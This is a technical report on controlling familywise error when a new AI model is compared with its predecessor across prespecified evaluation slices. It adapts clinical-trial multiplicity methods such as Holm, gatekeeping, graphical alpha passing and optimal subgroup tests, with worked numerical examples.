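# Familywise error control when a new AI model is compared with its predecessor across prespecified slices

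## The comparison, its slices and the errors it can make

Familywise error control limits the chance that a set of statistical tests produces even one false finding. John Tukey developed the underlying idea in 1953. Clinical trials use it because they may test a drug on several outcomes, or in all patients and then again in subgroups. AI developers face a similar problem when they compare a new model with its predecessor, the version it would replace. They give both models the same test items, then compare the scores over the whole suite and again on each slice, a subset of items that share a capability, language, topic or demographic group. Each additional slice gives them another chance to report a change that did not happen.

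Such comparisons can be very broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on coding, mathematics, health care, three multilingual benchmarks, political even-handedness and social bias. For clinical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) counts subgroups among the sources of false findings and asks sponsors to name every planned analysis before they see data. It makes sense to name slices in advance too, because a developer who picks the interesting ones after seeing the results has in effect tested every slice that might have looked interesting, and nobody can say afterwards how many there were.

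### Twenty slices and 10,000 items

The running example in this report is a suite of 10,000 items, each of which a model gets either right or wrong. Before running either model, the developer sorts the items into 20 disjoint slices of 500. The new model and its predecessor then both answer every item. The flip rate, which is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, is 10%.

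Each item's score is the new model's result minus the predecessor's. The score is +1 if only the new model gets the item right, −1 if only the predecessor does, and 0 if their results match. All items have equal weight, so the overall difference is the average score over all 10,000 items, and the difference on a slice is the average over its 500 items.

Write $f$ for the flip rate and $\delta$ for the true mean difference. The square of an item's score is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, so the mean square is $f$ and the variance of a single item is $f - \delta^2$. If the models do not truly differ, $\delta = 0$ and the variance is simply the flip rate. Averaging $n$ independent items divides it by $n$:

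$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean difference}) = \frac{f}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}.$$

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. In the example, it is $\sqrt{0.1/10{,}000}$, or 0.32 percentage points, for the whole suite and $\sqrt{0.1/500}$, or 1.41 points, for a slice. The SE for a slice is about four and a half times as large because a slice has a twentieth of the items.

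Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, derive this variance to check whether a compressed or otherwise optimised model has lost accuracy. For one variant of Llama-3.1 8B that stores part of its working memory at lower precision, they count flips on 9.03% of 25,282 items. The formula gives a standard error of 0.19 points, which matches the figure they report.

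The calculation depends on both models answering the same items. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing item-by-item differences and calls the resulting gain in precision "free". The size of the gain depends on how similar the models are. If both score about 50% and exactly one of them is right on 10% of items, treating their scores as independent would give an overall standard error of 0.71 points instead of 0.32.

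A 10% flip rate is on the low side for a new release. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small open models. Its counts imply flips on about 8% of grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. On the harder multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the same update flips about 26%, and the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 flips about 18%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many model pairs and offers the rule of thumb that the variance of the paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a model's accuracy. By that rule, a 10% flip rate fits a suite on which both models score near 89%, and comparisons are noisier on suites where accuracy is closer to 50%. A flip rate of 20% would raise the two standard errors to 0.45 and 2.0 points,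 so the example, if anything, understates the noise a developer would face.

### One test and its two errors

A null hypothesis is the statement that a test sets out to reject. For a slice of Spanish-language items it might be that the new model is no better in Spanish than its predecessor. A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction only, so when the developer tests for improvement in Spanish, even a steep drop there will not lead to a rejection. (A test for a drop is the same calculation with the sign reversed, and that is the direction Kübler and colleagues use.)

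Suppose the new model alone gets 33 of the 500 Spanish items right and the predecessor alone gets 17 right. The measured difference is 16 items, or 3.2 points. The z-statistic is the measured difference divided by its standard error, here 3.2/1.41 = 2.26. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far in the tested direction if there were no true difference, here about 0.012. The developer rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold, alpha, set at 0.05 in the running example. In a one-sided test, this requires a z-statistic above 1.645, or a gain of at least 2.33 points on a slice and 0.52 points overall.

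Two mistakes are possible. A Type I error is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true: the developer announces better Spanish when the Spanish has not improved. A Type II error is the failure to reject a false one, as when the Spanish really is better and the result falls short of the threshold. Alpha caps the probability of the first mistake for a single test. The second depends on how large the true difference is, and power is the probability of avoiding it, that is, of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated true difference exists. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, Kübler and colleagues give the power as

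$$1 - \Phi\left(1.645 - \delta\sqrt{n/f}\right)$$

at an alpha of 0.05. The whole suite and a single slice come out very differently.

| | Whole suite | One slice |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 500 |
| Expected flips | 1,000 | 50 |
| Standard error | 0.32 points | 1.41 points |
| Gain needed to reject at 0.05 | 0.52 points | 2.33 points |
| Power if the true gain is 1 point | 94% | 17% |
| True gain needed for 80% power | 0.79 points | 3.5 points |

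The overall test is nearly certain to detect a true one-point gain, but the test on any given slice will usually miss it. The FDA warns sponsors that a test may fail to reject a null hypothesis merely because the sample was too small, and a 500-item slice is a good example of such a sample. A result of "no significant change in Spanish" is compatible with a real change of a point or two in either direction.

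### From one test to twenty

Suppose the new model is exactly as good as its predecessor on every slice, and the developer tests all 20 slices for improvement at the 0.05 level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no improvement. The slices share no items, so the tests are independent if the items are. In that case, the chance that all 20 tests find no improvement is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false improvement. On average, the developer will find one false improvement.

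The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one Type I error in a stated family of tests. For the release above, it is the chance that the announcement credits the new model with at least one improvement it does not have. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses the same definition for AI evaluations generally. For $m$ independent tests of true null hypotheses, each at level alpha,

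$$\mathrm{FWER} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

With each test run at 0.05, the chance of at least one false finding is 10% for two independent tests, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The FDA's illustration uses 2.5%, the chance of a false claim of benefit that drug trials usually allow, and gives about 5% for two independent outcomes, 7% for three and 22% for ten. A developer who used the 2.5% threshold for 20 slices would still face a 40% chance of at least one false finding.

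The definition includes the word "stated" because the FWER depends on which tests the developer decides to put in the family. But adding the overall test to the 20 slice tests changes the FWER very little, since the overall difference is the average of the slice differences, so its test partly repeats theirs. The FWER for all 21 tests is between 64% and 66%.

Correlated tests generally inflate the FWER less than independent ones because their false rejections tend to occur together, and an evaluation with several false rejections counts only once towards the FWER. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tests all six pairs at 0.05. Independent tests would give an FWER of about 26%. The simulated rate is 19% because many of the pairs share a model, but this is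 still almost four times the intended 5%. Overlapping slices would have a similar effect in a release comparison. For example, a slice of Spanish items and a slice of medical items share the Spanish medical questions.

Mandujano Reyes also compares the real scores of six open models of similar strength on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, which makes 15 pairs. Five differences pass the 0.05 threshold when each pair is tested alone, and three remain after a correction for the number of tests. The other two may have been noise or real differences too small for the stricter threshold, and nobody can tell which from these data. Any such correction risks missing real differences.

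### Weak and strong control

A procedure controls the FWER if it keeps the rate at or below alpha. Weak control guarantees this only when every null hypothesis in the family is true, which for a release means that the new model has improved on no slice. Strong control guarantees it whichever null hypotheses are true, so it also covers a model that is better at coding and mathematics but unchanged in Spanish.

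A developer could first test the overall difference at 0.05 and, only if that test rejects, test each slice at 0.05 with no correction. When nothing has improved anywhere, the first test rejects at most 5% of the time. A false finding on a slice can occur only after that rejection, so the rule has weak control.

Now suppose the new model gains 4 points on ten slices and stays level on the other ten. These real gains make the overall difference 2 points, more than six standard errors, so the first test rejects almost every time. Because it rejects, the developer goes on to run uncorrected tests on the slices, including the ten where nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false improvement among those ten is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%.

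The second case, in which at least one null hypothesis is false, is the usual one for a release. Developers replace a model because they have made a better one, and the improvement is seldom uniform. Sheng and Lu report accuracy for five updates within model families on six benchmarks each. Of the 30 changes, 29 are gains, ranging from about 1 point to more than 35. Llama 3.1 gains 23.6 points over Llama 3 on a set of competition mathematics problems, far more than chance could produce. On MMLU-Pro it scores 0.6 points lower, but the standard error implied by the flips is about 0.8 points, so that change can't be distinguished from zero. Weak control offers no guarantee for this update, because at least one of its null hypotheses is clearly false.

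These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025, but frontier models show the same unevenness. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across its capability tests and roughly comparable on its safeguards tests. It also finds that the new model is more accurate overall but invents factual claims slightly more often.

Weak control would be nearly enough for some comparisons. Kübler and colleagues run the same Llama model a second time, and then with different software and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items flip although the model has not changed, and none of their tests finds a significant loss. In that setting "no difference anywhere" is a plausible hypothesis, and rejecting it would point to a fault in the software. For a new model the hypothesis is usually false, and the open question is which slices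 changed. For clinical trials, the FDA likewise asks for strong control, which limits the chance of a false favourable conclusion "regardless of which and how many of these endpoints" have no effect.

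## How trials test an overall effect and subgroup effects together

Most procedures that give clinical trials strong control are versions of closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published in 1976. For example, suppose a sponsor tests a drug in two equal subgroups, patients with a certain genetic marker (subgroup 1) and patients without it (subgroup 2). The sponsor wants to know whether the drug helps in the whole population and in each subgroup, so there are three one-sided null hypotheses. Alpha is 0.05, as in the running example, although drug trials usually use 0.025.

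The z-statistics come out at 2.33 in subgroup 1 and 0.25 in subgroup 2. The overall effect is the average of two independent and equally noisy estimates, so its z-statistic is

$$z_{\text{all}} = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{2.33 + 0.25}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.82.$$

The p-values are 0.0099 for subgroup 1, 0.40 for subgroup 2 and 0.034 overall. Without correction, the sponsor would claim an effect overall and in subgroup 1. Whether the sponsor can still make both claims after a correction depends on the procedure.

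### Closed testing

The procedure has three steps.

1. List the three null hypotheses and every combination of them: overall with subgroup 1, overall with subgroup 2, the two subgroups together, and all three. A combination is true only if each of its members is true.
2. For each entry on the list, choose a test that wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.
3. Reject a hypothesis only if its own test rejects and the test of every combination that includes it rejects too.

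To claim an effect in subgroup 1, the sponsor therefore needs four rejections: subgroup 1 alone, its two pairs, and all three together.

If some of the null hypotheses are true, the combination of exactly those hypotheses is also true, and the sponsor cannot reject any of them without also rejecting that combination. The test of that combination wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time, so the chance of even one Type I error is at most 5%. This bound holds whichever hypotheses are true, which is called strong control.

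The second step leaves the choice of tests open, and procedures differ mainly in which tests they use. With an overall test and 20 slices, the full list would have 2,097,151 entries, so the common procedures use shortcuts that reach the same answer without working through all of them.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni method splits alpha among the hypotheses. With three hypotheses, each gets 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so the sponsor can claim an effect in subgroup 1 (p = 0.0099) but not overall (p = 0.034). The method works whatever the correlation between the tests, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The shares can be unequal. In an FDA example, four endpoints get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of alpha, and the sponsor sets these weights in advance by clinical importance or likelihood of success.

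On the 10,000-item suite, splitting the familywise error rate equally among the overall test and 20 slice tests would give each test a significance level of 0.0024. A slice would then need a measured gain of 4.0 points to be significant, compared with 2.33 without correction. If the developer instead gave 0.03 to the overall test and 0.001 to each slice test, the overall threshold would be 0.59 points, barely above the uncorrected 0.52, but the slice threshold would rise to 4.4.

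Holm's 1979 procedure recovers some of this loss. The sponsor compares the smallest p-value with alpha/3, the next with alpha/2 and the largest with alpha, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Here 0.0099 is below 0.0167, but 0.034 is above 0.025, so the sponsor can again claim an effect only in subgroup 1. Holm's procedure is equivalent to closed testing with a Bonferroni test for every combination of hypotheses. The overall claim fails because the test that combines it with subgroup 2 does not reject, since neither 0.034 nor 0.40 is below 0.025.

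Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni and needs no further assumption. The FDA mentions one reason to use plain Bonferroni anyway, which is that it leaves more power for secondary endpoints. The Hochberg procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. It can reject more hypotheses than Holm, but it can lose control of the error rate when tests are negatively correlated. On these data it gives the same answer as Holm.

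The answer also depends on which hypotheses are in the family. If the sponsor had never planned to test subgroup 2, Holm's thresholds would have been 0.025 and 0.05, and both of the other claims would have met them. This is a good reason to keep a family small, provided the sponsor chooses it before seeing the data.

### Fixed sequences and gates

In a fixed sequence, the sponsor ranks the hypotheses in advance and tests each at the full 0.05, moving on only after a rejection. If the order is overall, subgroup 1, subgroup 2, the sponsor rejects the overall null hypothesis (p = 0.034) and the one for subgroup 1 (p = 0.0099), but fails to reject the one for subgroup 2 and stops. The sponsor can claim an effect overall and in subgroup 1, which is one more claim than under Holm. The sponsor doesn't need to split alpha because any Type I error requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis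 in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the z-statistic in subgroup 2 were −0.20 instead of 0.25, a shift of less than half a standard error. The overall z-statistic falls to 1.51 and its p-value rises to 0.066, so the sequence stops at the first test. The sponsor can then claim nothing, even though the result in subgroup 1 has not changed. Holm's procedure still rejects the null hypothesis for subgroup 1.

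In the FDA's more extreme example, the first endpoint in the sequence has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001, and the sponsor cannot claim the second. Testing it anyway would bring back the multiplicity problem. The order therefore matters a great deal, and the FDA notes that sponsors often can't know the best order in advance. Long sequences are especially likely to stop before the end. If each of 20 slices had a true gain large enough for 80% power, a developer testing them in sequence would find significant gains on all of the first five about a third of the time, and on all 20 about 1% of the time.

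Gatekeeping puts families of hypotheses in order instead of single ones. In serial gatekeeping, the sponsor must reject every hypothesis in the first family before testing the next. For a release, the overall difference could be the only member of the first family and the 20 slices could form the second, with Holm applied among them. This repairs the rule that gave only weak control, in which the developer tested the overall difference and then all the slices without correction. If the model has not improved overall, any false finding must begin with a false overall rejection, which happens at most 5% of the time. If it has improved overall, the only possible errors are on slices, and Holm limits those to 5%. (With just two subgroups Holm is unnecessary behind the gate, a fact that Rosenbaum's procedure exploits, because an overall improvement leaves at most one subgroup without one.)

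The gate has the same weakness as a fixed sequence, because no slice can be tested if the overall test narrowly misses significance. Parallel gatekeeping is less strict and allows testing of the second family after any rejection in the first. But it requires a method for the first family, such as Bonferroni, that keeps each hypothesis's alpha separate, so that only the alpha from rejected hypotheses passes to the second family.

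Some testing plans branch after the first test. In an FDA example, a sponsor first tests whether a drug is non-inferior to an existing treatment, meaning that it is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. If that test succeeds, the sponsor may want to test whether the drug is better on the same endpoint and whether it is non-inferior on a second endpoint. Running both tests at the full 0.05 level could raise the combined chance of a Type I error above 5%, so the sponsor has to put them in order or split alpha between them.

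### Passing alpha along a graph

Bretz and colleagues published a graphical method in 2009 that lets a sponsor build a procedure between Holm and a fixed sequence. Each hypothesis starts with a share of alpha, and the shares add up to 0.05. Weighted arrows connect the hypotheses. When a hypothesis is rejected, its alpha moves along the arrows leaving it. Each arrow's weight is the fraction it carries, and these weights add up to 1.

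Write $\alpha_j$ for the alpha at hypothesis $j$ and $w_{jk}$ for the weight on the arrow from $j$ to $k$. After rejecting hypothesis $i$, the sponsor removes it from the graph and updates the rest:

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j + \alpha_i w_{ij}, \qquad w_{jk} \leftarrow \frac{w_{jk} + w_{ji}w_{ik}}{1 - w_{ji}w_{ij}}.$$

The left-hand rule redistributes the alpha freed by rejecting hypothesis $i$ to the remaining hypotheses. The right-hand rule reconnects the arrows that passed through $i$. The sponsor repeats this until no remaining p-value is below its hypothesis's alpha, and the final set of rejections does not depend on the order of testing. A fixed sequence is a graph in which the first hypothesis starts with all the alpha and a single arrow leads from each hypothesis to the next. Holm's procedure is a graph in which every hypothesis starts with an equal share of the alpha and has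 equally weighted arrows to all the others.

For the small trial, the sponsor might assign an alpha of 0.025 to the overall test and 0.0125 to each subgroup test. If a subgroup test rejects its null hypothesis, all of its alpha moves to the overall test. If the overall test rejects, its alpha is split equally between the subgroup tests. Suppose the subgroup z-statistics are 2.33 and 0.25. The overall p-value of 0.034 is above 0.025, but the subgroup 1 test rejects because its p-value of 0.0099 is below 0.0125. Its alpha moves to the overall test, which now has 0.0375 and also rejects. If the z-statistics are instead 2.33 and −0.20, the subgroup 1 test still rejects, but the overall p-value of 0.066 is above 0.0375.

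The graph does well in both of these cases, but it can miss the overall effect when a drug helps both subgroups modestly. If both z-statistics are 1.20, the overall p-value is 0.045. A fixed sequence that starts with the overall test detects this effect, but the graph misses it because half of alpha is reserved for the subgroups.

| Subgroup z-statistics | Overall p-value | Claims under Holm | Claims under the fixed sequence | Claims under the graph |
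|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 and 0.25 | 0.034 | Subgroup 1 | Overall and subgroup 1 | Overall and subgroup 1 |
| 2.33 and −0.20 | 0.066 | Subgroup 1 | None | Subgroup 1 |
| 1.20 and 1.20 | 0.045 | None | Overall | None |

So the best choice depends on what the sponsor expects the drug to do, and the sponsor has to commit to that choice without knowing whether the expectation is right.

The more elaborate procedures also make results harder to report. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European medicines regulator EMEA (now EMA), warns that many of them have no matching confidence intervals. An ordinary interval can then exclude zero for an effect that the procedure does not allow the sponsor to claim. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory Issues with Multiplicity in Drug Approval and Current Controversies*, holds that the test should take precedence when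 the two conflict. A developer who publishes uncorrected intervals next to corrected tests would have the same problem.

### Using the overlap between the tests

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests. When one test covers the whole population and another covers part of it, the relationship is known. A lucky result in subgroup 1 raises the overall z-statistic too. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere and a subgroup contains a share $w$ of the patients,

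$$\mathrm{corr}(z_{\text{all}}, z_{\text{sub}}) = \sqrt{w}.$$

When a subgroup contains half the patients, the correlation between its test statistic and the overall one is 0.71. If the sponsor plans to test only the overall effect and subgroup 1, Bonferroni sets the significance level of each test at 0.025. The chance of at least one false rejection is then about 4.2%, so the sponsor could raise both levels to about 0.030 and still keep the FWER at 5%.

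Spiessens and Debois proposed adjusted levels of this kind in 2010, borrowing from the theory of interim analyses, in which the early patients are also part of the final sample. The gain is larger when the shares are unequal. If the overall test gets 0.04, subgroup 1 gets 0.01 under Bonferroni but about 0.019 when the correlation is taken into account. A subgroup p-value of 0.015 would then be low enough to support a claim, which it would not be under Bonferroni. In closed testing, these levels apply to the combination of the two hypotheses. Once the sponsor has rejected the combination, it can test each hypothesis separately at the full 0.05.

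Song and Chi's 2007 method adds the condition that, if the overall test fails, the sponsor may test the subgroup only when the overall p-value is below a second, looser limit. This makes clinical sense, because a strong effect in half the patients and none overall would suggest that the drug harms the other half. The condition also rules out some false rejections, which allows a higher significance level for the subgroup test. If the sponsor tests the overall effect at 0.04 and requires an overall p-value of no more than 0.10 before testing the subgroup, the subgroup level could rise from 0.019 to about 0.041, by the same bivariate normal calculation. Alosh and Huque developed similar strategies, in which a subgroup claim requires some minimum overall efficacy and the subgroup's alpha can depend on the strength of the overall result.

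These methods suit a trial with one large subgroup of special interest, but they are much less useful to a developer with many small slices. The test on a slice with a twentieth of the items has a correlation of only 0.22 with the overall test. If the overall test is run at the 0.04 level, using that correlation raises the level for the slice from 0.010 to about 0.011. Using the correlation would help more when slices share many items with one another. For such cases the FDA describes resampling methods, which estimate the joint behaviour of all the tests from the data. Their power increases with the correlation, but they usually need large samples, and the sponsor may have to run simulations to confirm that they control the error rate.

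### Subgroup claims and consistency checks

The FDA wrote its 2022 guidance for trials with several endpoints. The agency says the methods generally apply to patient subgroups too, but it does not address subgroups specifically. It mostly avoids recommending one method over another and tells sponsors to choose in advance the most powerful method that suits the trial and controls the error rate.

Once a trial has shown an effect on an endpoint, the sponsor can describe how the effect varies across subgroups, and the drug's label may include that description without p-values. But to draw a definitive conclusion about a subgroup, the sponsor must include it in the planned testing procedure.

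European guidance makes the same distinction more sharply, with a separate document for each side. The 2002 document on multiplicity covers claims. To claim a benefit in a particular subgroup, a sponsor must specify the null hypothesis and a suitable confirmatory analysis in advance. EMEA also considers it "highly unlikely" that it would accept such a claim without a significant overall effect. Holm therefore loses much of its advantage in the trial with z-statistics of 2.33 and −0.20, because the regulator would probably refuse the subgroup claim that Holm permits.

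Practice may have loosened since then. By 2017 Benda listed subpopulations among the cases in which a trial can succeed on either of two hypotheses, as long as the sponsor controls the error rate for both. A single pooled test would not be enough, because rejecting the hypothesis that the drug works in neither population does not show where it works. EMA's *Concept paper on the need for a guideline on multiplicity issues* (2012) had proposed revising the multiplicity guidance to cover confirmatory conclusions in subgroups. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) still listed that revision as ongoing.

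EMA's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) covers consistency checks, which are usually done after a trial has shown an overall benefit, to see whether that benefit extends to all the relevant kinds of patient. EMA does not require separate proof of efficacy in every important subgroup. It also recommends against correcting for the number of subgroups, because the purpose is to find subgroups that deserve a closer look and a correction would hide some of them. EMA considers missing a real difference just as important an error as finding a false one.

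The standard tool for such a check is an interaction test, which compares the effect between subgroups. In the trial with z-statistics of 2.33 and 0.25, the effect is significant in subgroup 1 and not in subgroup 2, but the z-statistic for the difference is (2.33 − 0.25)/√2, or 1.47, with a two-sided p-value of 0.14. The data are therefore compatible with the same effect in both subgroups and do not show that the drug works only in subgroup 1.

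A nonsignificant interaction test is compatible with a large difference between subgroup effects, because interaction tests have little power. With two equal subgroups, the difference between the subgroup effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If a trial has 80% power to detect an overall effect at the one-sided 0.05 level, a two-sided interaction test at 5% will detect a difference as large as that effect about 24% of the time. Raising the interaction test's level to 20% increases its power to about 49%, but it also produces a false signal in one trial out of five when no difference exists. EMA recommends levels above 5% because of the low power, and it does not accept an interaction p-value alone as grounds for a decision.

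EMA judges whether a subgroup signal is credible instead of applying a correction. It mainly considers whether there was a biological reason to expect the difference and whether other trials show it too. EMA deliberately treats favourable and harmful findings differently. A sponsor cannot dismiss a harmful result merely because nobody had planned to look at that subgroup. But if the overall test has failed and the sponsor searches for a subgroup in which the drug seemed to work, EMA will usually want another trial.

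A developer who announces that a new model is better at Spanish is making a subgroup claim. Checking 20 slices for signs of a loss hidden by an overall gain is a consistency check, for which trial regulators would not ask for familywise error control.

### Effects that cancel

All of these procedures assume that each test has its nominal Type I error rate. *Family-Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials with Overlapping Populations* (Luschei and Brannath, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail when a treatment helps some patients and harms others.

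In their example, three groups make up 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 of the patient population, and the treatment effects are 0, 4 and −1. The gain in the second group offsets the loss in the third, so the average effect is zero both in the whole population and in the second and third groups combined. Both null hypotheses are therefore true. The standard analysis, with a critical value that takes the correlation into account, should reject at least one of them 2.5% of the time, but in simulations it does so 18% to 19% of the time.

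The problem comes from random variation in the mix of patients. A trial of 600 people should include about 100 from the second group, but by chance it might include 110. The benefit then outweighs the harm in the sample, and the treatment appears to work on average. The standard analysis treats the group sizes as fixed, so its standard error ignores this variation. Larger trials do not help, because the error from the mix and the standard error shrink at the same rate. Luschei and Brannath point out that the problem also occurs with a single population, so the multiplicity correction is not the cause. Their formulas imply a false rejection rate of about 17% for a test of the whole population alone.

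The effects in this example are very large, though. Patients' outcomes within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an effect of 4 is eight standard deviations. In broader simulations with 500 patients, the error rate is 2.6% when there are no differences between groups, 6.5% when the first effect drawn is at most two standard deviations, and 31% when it can be as large as 20 standard deviations. Most drugs would have effects near the low end of that range.

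A parametric bootstrap, which redraws the group sizes along with the outcomes, lowers the error rate from 31% to 3.4%; with 1,000 patients, the rate is 2.8%. Another method includes the differences between a population's groups in that population's variance. It keeps the error rate below 2.5% in the main simulations, but its power can fall from 96% to 6% when patients on the control treatment also differ greatly from group to group.

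A release comparison can avoid this problem by fixing the mix of slices in advance. The suite in the running example has exactly 500 items in each slice, and the overall difference uses stated weights, so the mix cannot vary by chance. Gains on some slices can still cancel losses on others, but the overall test remains valid for the weighted average. The problem would arise if the developer sampled items from user traffic, wanted to draw a conclusion about the average over all traffic, and used a standard error that treated the sampled mix of topics as fixed.

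## What subgroup power costs in overall power

When a sponsor reserves part of alpha for subgroups, the overall test becomes harder to pass. This is why the graph missed a modest benefit shared by both subgroups in the small trial. In *Optimal Tests of Treatment Effects for the Overall Population and Two Subpopulations*, Rosenblum, Liu and Yen (2013) searched over all possible testing procedures for the one with the best subgroup power at each level of overall power. Their results therefore show the least overall power a sponsor must give up to reach a given subgroup power in the kind of trial they consider.

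The example comes from two trials of maraviroc, an HIV drug taken alongside other antiretrovirals. The trials suggested that it helped more in patients whose other drugs were doing less to suppress the virus. A sponsor planning a trial of a similar drug would want to know whether it works both on average and in each of the two groups.

### The optimisation problem

Let $p_k$ be the share of patients in subgroup $k$ and $z_k$ its z-statistic. The true mean of $z_k$ is $\delta_k$, the subgroup's true effect divided by its standard error. If outcomes are equally variable everywhere, the overall z-statistic is a weighted sum:

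$$z_{\text{all}} = \rho_1 z_1 + \rho_2 z_2, \qquad \rho_k = \sqrt{p_k}.$$

The three null hypotheses are $\delta_1 \le 0$, $\delta_2 \le 0$ and $\rho_1\delta_1 + \rho_2\delta_2 \le 0$. A procedure must keep the FWER at or below 0.05 for every possible pair of true effects. It must also reach the required overall power, such as 90%, when both subgroups get the smallest benefit that matters clinically.

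Among the procedures that meet both constraints, Rosenblum and colleagues look for the one that misses the fewest subgroup benefits. They count one unit of loss each time a procedure fails to reject the null hypothesis for a subgroup that has at least the minimum benefit. They average the loss over four scenarios: the drug helps nobody, only subgroup 1, only subgroup 2, or both subgroups.

The trial is just large enough to give the standard overall test 90% power when both subgroups benefit. With two equal subgroups, $z_{\text{all}}$ then has a mean of 2.93, and each subgroup's z-statistic has a mean of 2.07. This would be equivalent to a true gain of 0.93 points on each of two 5,000-item slices of the 10,000-item suite.

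### Turning the search into a linear program

A testing procedure specifies which hypotheses to reject for every possible pair $(z_1, z_2)$. There are infinitely many possible procedures, and strong control adds a constraint for each of infinitely many pairs of true effects. Rosenblum and colleagues make the problem finite by dividing the region where $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie between −5 and 5 into about 250,000 squares, each 0.02 wide, and requiring the procedure to make the same rejections throughout each square.

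For each square $r$ and each set of hypotheses $s$, the variable $m_{rs}$ is the probability that the procedure rejects exactly the set $s$ when the data fall in $r$. Six sets need a variable. Rejecting nothing doesn't need its own variable, and the procedure never needs to reject both subgroup hypotheses without the overall one, because a drug that helps both subgroups must help overall. Across all squares, this gives 1,506,006 variables.

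The probability of a familywise error is then a weighted sum of these variables:

$$\sum_{r} P_{\delta_1,\delta_2}(r) \sum_{s \text{ contains a true null}} m_{rs} \le 0.05.$$

Here $P_{\delta_1,\delta_2}(r)$ is the probability that the data fall in square $r$, which any statistical package can compute from the normal distribution. Overall power and expected loss are also weighted sums, so the whole problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software can solve even when it is very large. Nearly all of the 1.76 million constraints only require the $m_{rs}$ to be valid probabilities, so they involve just a few variables each, which makes the problem easier to solve.

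The program checks the FWER at 105 pairs of true effects, all on the lines where one of the three effects is zero. Rosenblum and colleagues then check a much finer grid and bound the FWER between its points, verifying that it stays below 0.05 for every pair. They also show that the expected loss is within 0.005 of the best that any procedure could achieve, with or without the squares.

### Two points of overall power

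A procedure that keeps the full 90% overall power must reject the overall null hypothesis exactly when the standard test does. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the basic result on most powerful tests. When the standard test doesn't reject, the procedure can't reject any hypothesis. The only remaining choice is which subgroup claims to add after an overall rejection.

This is a serious restriction if the drug helps only one of two equal subgroups. The overall z-statistic then has a mean of 1.46, and the standard test rejects 43% of the time. No procedure with 90% overall power can detect the subgroup benefit more than 43% of the time, and the optimal one detects it 39% of the time. A trial that tested only this subgroup, with the same patients and the full 0.05 significance level, would have 66% power.

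Lowering the required overall power to 88% raises the power to detect a benefit confined to one subgroup from 39% to 51%. The optimal procedure can then reject a subgroup's null hypothesis on strong evidence from that subgroup, even when the standard overall test does not reject.

| | Equal subgroups, 90% overall power | Equal subgroups, 88% overall power | 63% in subgroup 1, 90% overall power | 63% in subgroup 1, 88% overall power |
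|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power for subgroup 1 when only it benefits | 39% | 51% | 55% | 67% |
| Power for subgroup 2 when only it benefits | 39% | 51% | 25% | 30% |
| Average subgroup power when both benefit | 65% | 66% | 64% | 64% |

The trade is so favourable because a test with 90% power loses little power when its alpha is slightly reduced. The overall test still has 88% power at an alpha of 0.04 instead of 0.05. Bonferroni would leave the remaining 0.01 for the subgroups, but because the overall and subgroup tests share data, a correction that accounts for the overlap can give the subgroups a larger alpha.

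A fairly simple rule achieves most of the gain. If the overall p-value is below 0.04, the analyst claims an overall effect and tests each subgroup at 0.05. Otherwise, the analyst claims an effect in any subgroup whose own p-value is below 0.011. For equal subgroups, under the normal distribution, this rule has an FWER of at most 5%, 88% overall power, and 49% power for a benefit in one subgroup, two percentage points below the optimum.

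Further reductions in overall power add less subgroup power, and reductions below 84% add almost none. At 84%, the overall test would already be run at a significance level of about 0.027, leaving nearly half of alpha for the subgroups.

Whether it is worth giving up even the first two points of overall power depends on what the sponsor expects. The 12-point gain applies only when the drug helps one subgroup and not the other. If it helps both, average subgroup power rises from 65% to 66%, so a sponsor confident of a uniform benefit gives up two points of overall power for about one point of subgroup power.

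### Paying with patients instead

The sponsor can also keep overall power at 90% by enrolling more patients. With 6% more patients, the power to detect a benefit confined to one subgroup rises from 42% to 52%. This works because the larger trial would have about 91.4% overall power at the 0.05 level, so the overall test can run at about 0.042 and still have 90%.

(The starting figure here is 42%, not 39%, and Rosenblum and colleagues do not explain the difference. One likely reason is that their supplementary sample-size calculations give weight only to scenarios in which a single subgroup benefits, which would allow slightly more power there.)

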